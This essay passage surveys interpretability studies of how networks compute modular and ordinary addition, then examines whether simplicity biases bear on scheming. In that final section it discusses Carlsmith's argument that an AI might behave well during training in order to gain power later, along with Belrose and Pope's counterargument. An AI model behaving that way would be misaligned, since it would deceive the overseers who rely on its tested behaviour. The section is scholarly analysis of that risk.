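On a 12-hour clock face, 10 + 3 and 5 + 8 both give 1, and the midpoint of each pair lies on the line through the center 15 degrees from the vertical. The pizza algorithm finds the right line using absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. The clock algorithm needs multiplication, which attention can provide.

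The pizza algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the same as that of 2 and 8, the centre of the clock face, although the sums differ. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

Adjusting how much a transformer used attention also changed the mechanism. Low settings favoured the pizza algorithm and high settings favoured the clock algorithm, though wider networks needed more attention before they favoured the clock. Both types of network got every sum right. Their raw scores differed, but f records only the labels, so they had the same f.

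This is clear evidence that a function doesn't determine the mechanism that computes it, but it isn't evidence against compact procedures, since the clock and the pizza are both compact. The networks that fitted neither description are a bigger problem for the claim that simple functions have compact mechanisms. By a strict test, only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for future work. By contrast, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

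### One algorithm at a higher level

Two later studies argue that the clock and the pizza are more alike than they first seemed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes both as versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders after division by several numbers. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

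A prime such as 59 can't be split up this way. Instead, each neuron responds to numbers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency. One frequency leaves several plausible answers, and combining frequencies singles out the correct one.

Adding up the clock's scores over several frequencies widens the correct answer's lead. With one frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.994, a lead of 0.006. Zhong and colleagues found frequencies 3, 17 and 44 in one pizza network. If we add up the clock's scores for those three frequencies, the correct answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer scores 1.94, a lead of 1.06.

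McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their bound, six random frequencies are enough to give the correct answer a lead of at least 0.6 with 95% probability when the modulus is 59. For modulus 59,000, the table of sums is a million times larger, but eleven frequencies are enough for a lead of at least 1.1 with the same probability. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically.

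Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock doesn't occur naturally in practice. They examined the inputs to groups of neurons with the same frequency, including neurons from networks that Zhong's group published. In both the supposed clock and the pizza, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation and formed the same disc. When a network received the two numbers side by side, rather than already added or mixed, it instead formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The disc is a projection of this torus onto two dimensions.

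This weakens the case for two separate algorithms. But Zhong's group distinguished them by how the output scores depended on the inputs, and a shared geometry in the first layer doesn't by itself remove those differences. The later analysis also assumes that each neuron receives one wave in a plus one wave in b, so it may not apply to the networks without circles.

All three studies trained their networks with weight decay, which may have contributed as much as the prior over functions to the compact mechanisms they found. None of them examined random weights that happen to compute modular addition.

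### Partial rules in language models

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models trained on ordinary text answer arithmetic prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different prompt and measured how the answer's probability changed. The components with the largest effects formed a circuit that, by their measure, accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In each middle and late layer, the circuit needed only about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the layer.

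Many of these neurons followed recognisable partial rules. One responded strongly to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to such rules. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation were specific to it. The researchers conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many rules each add a little to the score of the right answer. They also report that this mechanism already explained most of the models' accuracy early in training.

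The evidence for partial rules is strong, but the 91% figure depends on how the researchers defined a match. They chose the types of rule after looking at neurons' activity, and counted a neuron as following a rule if its strongest responses overlapped enough with the rule's predictions.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. Nikankin's study also included the first two, along with an earlier version of Llama. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number as a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The models then use a form of the clock algorithm to turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b.

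To test this, they replaced GPT-J's own representation of a number with an idealised helix. This raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real representation and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. The helix is therefore very likely part of how the model adds. For division and multiplication, the helix did less well than a generic nine-dimensional summary of the model's activity. GPT-J got only 80.5% of the sums right, whereas an exact clock algorithm would make no errors.

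The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 follows a partial rule, and its activity also repeats every ten numbers, like a circle in the helix. Together with a neuron for results from 150 to 159, it picks out 158. The approximate remainder algorithm combines partial tests in a similar way. It is compact because a short formula generates all of its tests, whereas each rule in a bag of heuristics has to be described separately.

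The difference matters for new inputs, because a rule for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with results between 1,150 and 1,180. But a compact mechanism doesn't necessarily extend to new inputs either. For example, a network trained on addition modulo 59 has no representation of the number 60.

### The program-synthesis reply

Zach Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) argues that deep learning searches for compact procedures. Furman defines a program as a composition of simple pieces that each use only a few inputs. He accepts that the function alone doesn't identify the program, since a complete lookup table and the trigonometric method give the same sums. In his view, the weights determine an "effective program", which determines the function.

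Furman argues that we can't define the simplicity of a function without referring to its implementations. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the shortest program that computes the function, but gradient descent has access only to the program the network currently implements. Two networks with identical outputs have the same loss, but their gradients can differ, so training may change them in different ways. A preference for simple functions could therefore come from a preference for simple effective programs.

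Redundancy in weight space could produce such a preference. If a ReLU unit with seven binary (0 or 1) inputs has only negative input weights and a negative bias, it outputs 0 for every input, and its outgoing weights can take any values. When these eight parameters are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, this happens with probability 1/256. If a unit with a particular job instead needs each of the eight to fall in a range that has probability 1/10, the combined probability is 10^(−8), about 390,000 times smaller. A program that leaves many units unused can therefore occupy much more of weight space than one that needs them all.

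Furman looks to singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies such redundancy, to make this precise. In its standard setting, the posterior probability of a well-fitting region shrinks roughly as n^(−λ), where n is the number of examples and λ is smaller for more redundant regions. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 5 in λ changes the probability by a factor of 10^20. The theory relates probability to redundancy, but connecting redundancy with short programs requires a separate argument.

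For the reply to work, someone would first have to define the effective program of a network and measure its size. Furman acknowledges this difficulty, because weights vary continuously and there is no obvious point at which one program becomes another. They would then have to show that, for a given function, compact programs fill more of weight space *in total* than all the alternatives. Redundancy could also favour partial rules, because when several rules cover the same input, the weights behind one can change without affecting the answer. Finally, training would have to find mechanisms in roughly those proportions, which is a stronger requirement than finding functions in the right proportions.

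Furman's clearest evidence is grokking, a delayed jump in accuracy on new inputs. In one experiment, a transformer quickly memorised a sample of sums modulo 113 but did no better than chance on the rest. After much more training, it suddenly got nearly all of them right, around when a circular structure formed in its weights. This is good evidence that training can replace memorised answers with a compact procedure. However, Furman notes that weight decay drives the change in this case, and that it is unclear how far the explanation extends.

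He also acknowledges that such clean results are rare. In his view, messy internals don't count against the hypothesis, because a neuroscientist who examined a game console's chip one transistor at a time would also fail to find the program. That is a fair warning about current methods, but if neither clean nor messy internals can count against the hypothesis, it needs some other test, such as whether it correctly predicts which unfamiliar inputs a network will handle.

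### Simplicity in arguments about scheming

Some arguments about advanced AI also rely on simplicity. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers whether a system might behave well in training so that it can later gain power for its own ends. One argument he examines starts from the fact that many goals could motivate such behaviour. Some may be simpler than the goal the developers intended, so a training process that favours simplicity might select one of those.

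A schemer and an honest system could give the same outputs throughout training, so a prior over those outputs can't favour either one. The argument works only if training favours compact mechanisms and the goal is a distinct part of the mechanism whose size affects that preference. Carlsmith himself thinks the advantage is probably small, because a system that already has a concept needs little extra machinery to make that concept a goal.

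In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticise the related argument that scheming is likely because many more goals lead to it than to honest behaviour. They reply that trained networks generalise, even though the same kind of counting would predict overfitting, since most functions that fit the training data fail on new inputs.

This is a strong objection to counting every possibility equally, and it relies only on the fact that training has a useful bias. To conclude that scheming is unlikely, we must also assume that good behaviour on the tested inputs continues on other inputs. Ordinary test accuracy can't establish this, because a schemer would also do well on ordinary tests. Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks store a goal in a separate place. If they are right, there is no separate goal whose length can be compared in the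 simplicity argument. A bag of heuristics would fit their view, but partial rules for arithmetic are only weak evidence about how a network would represent goals.
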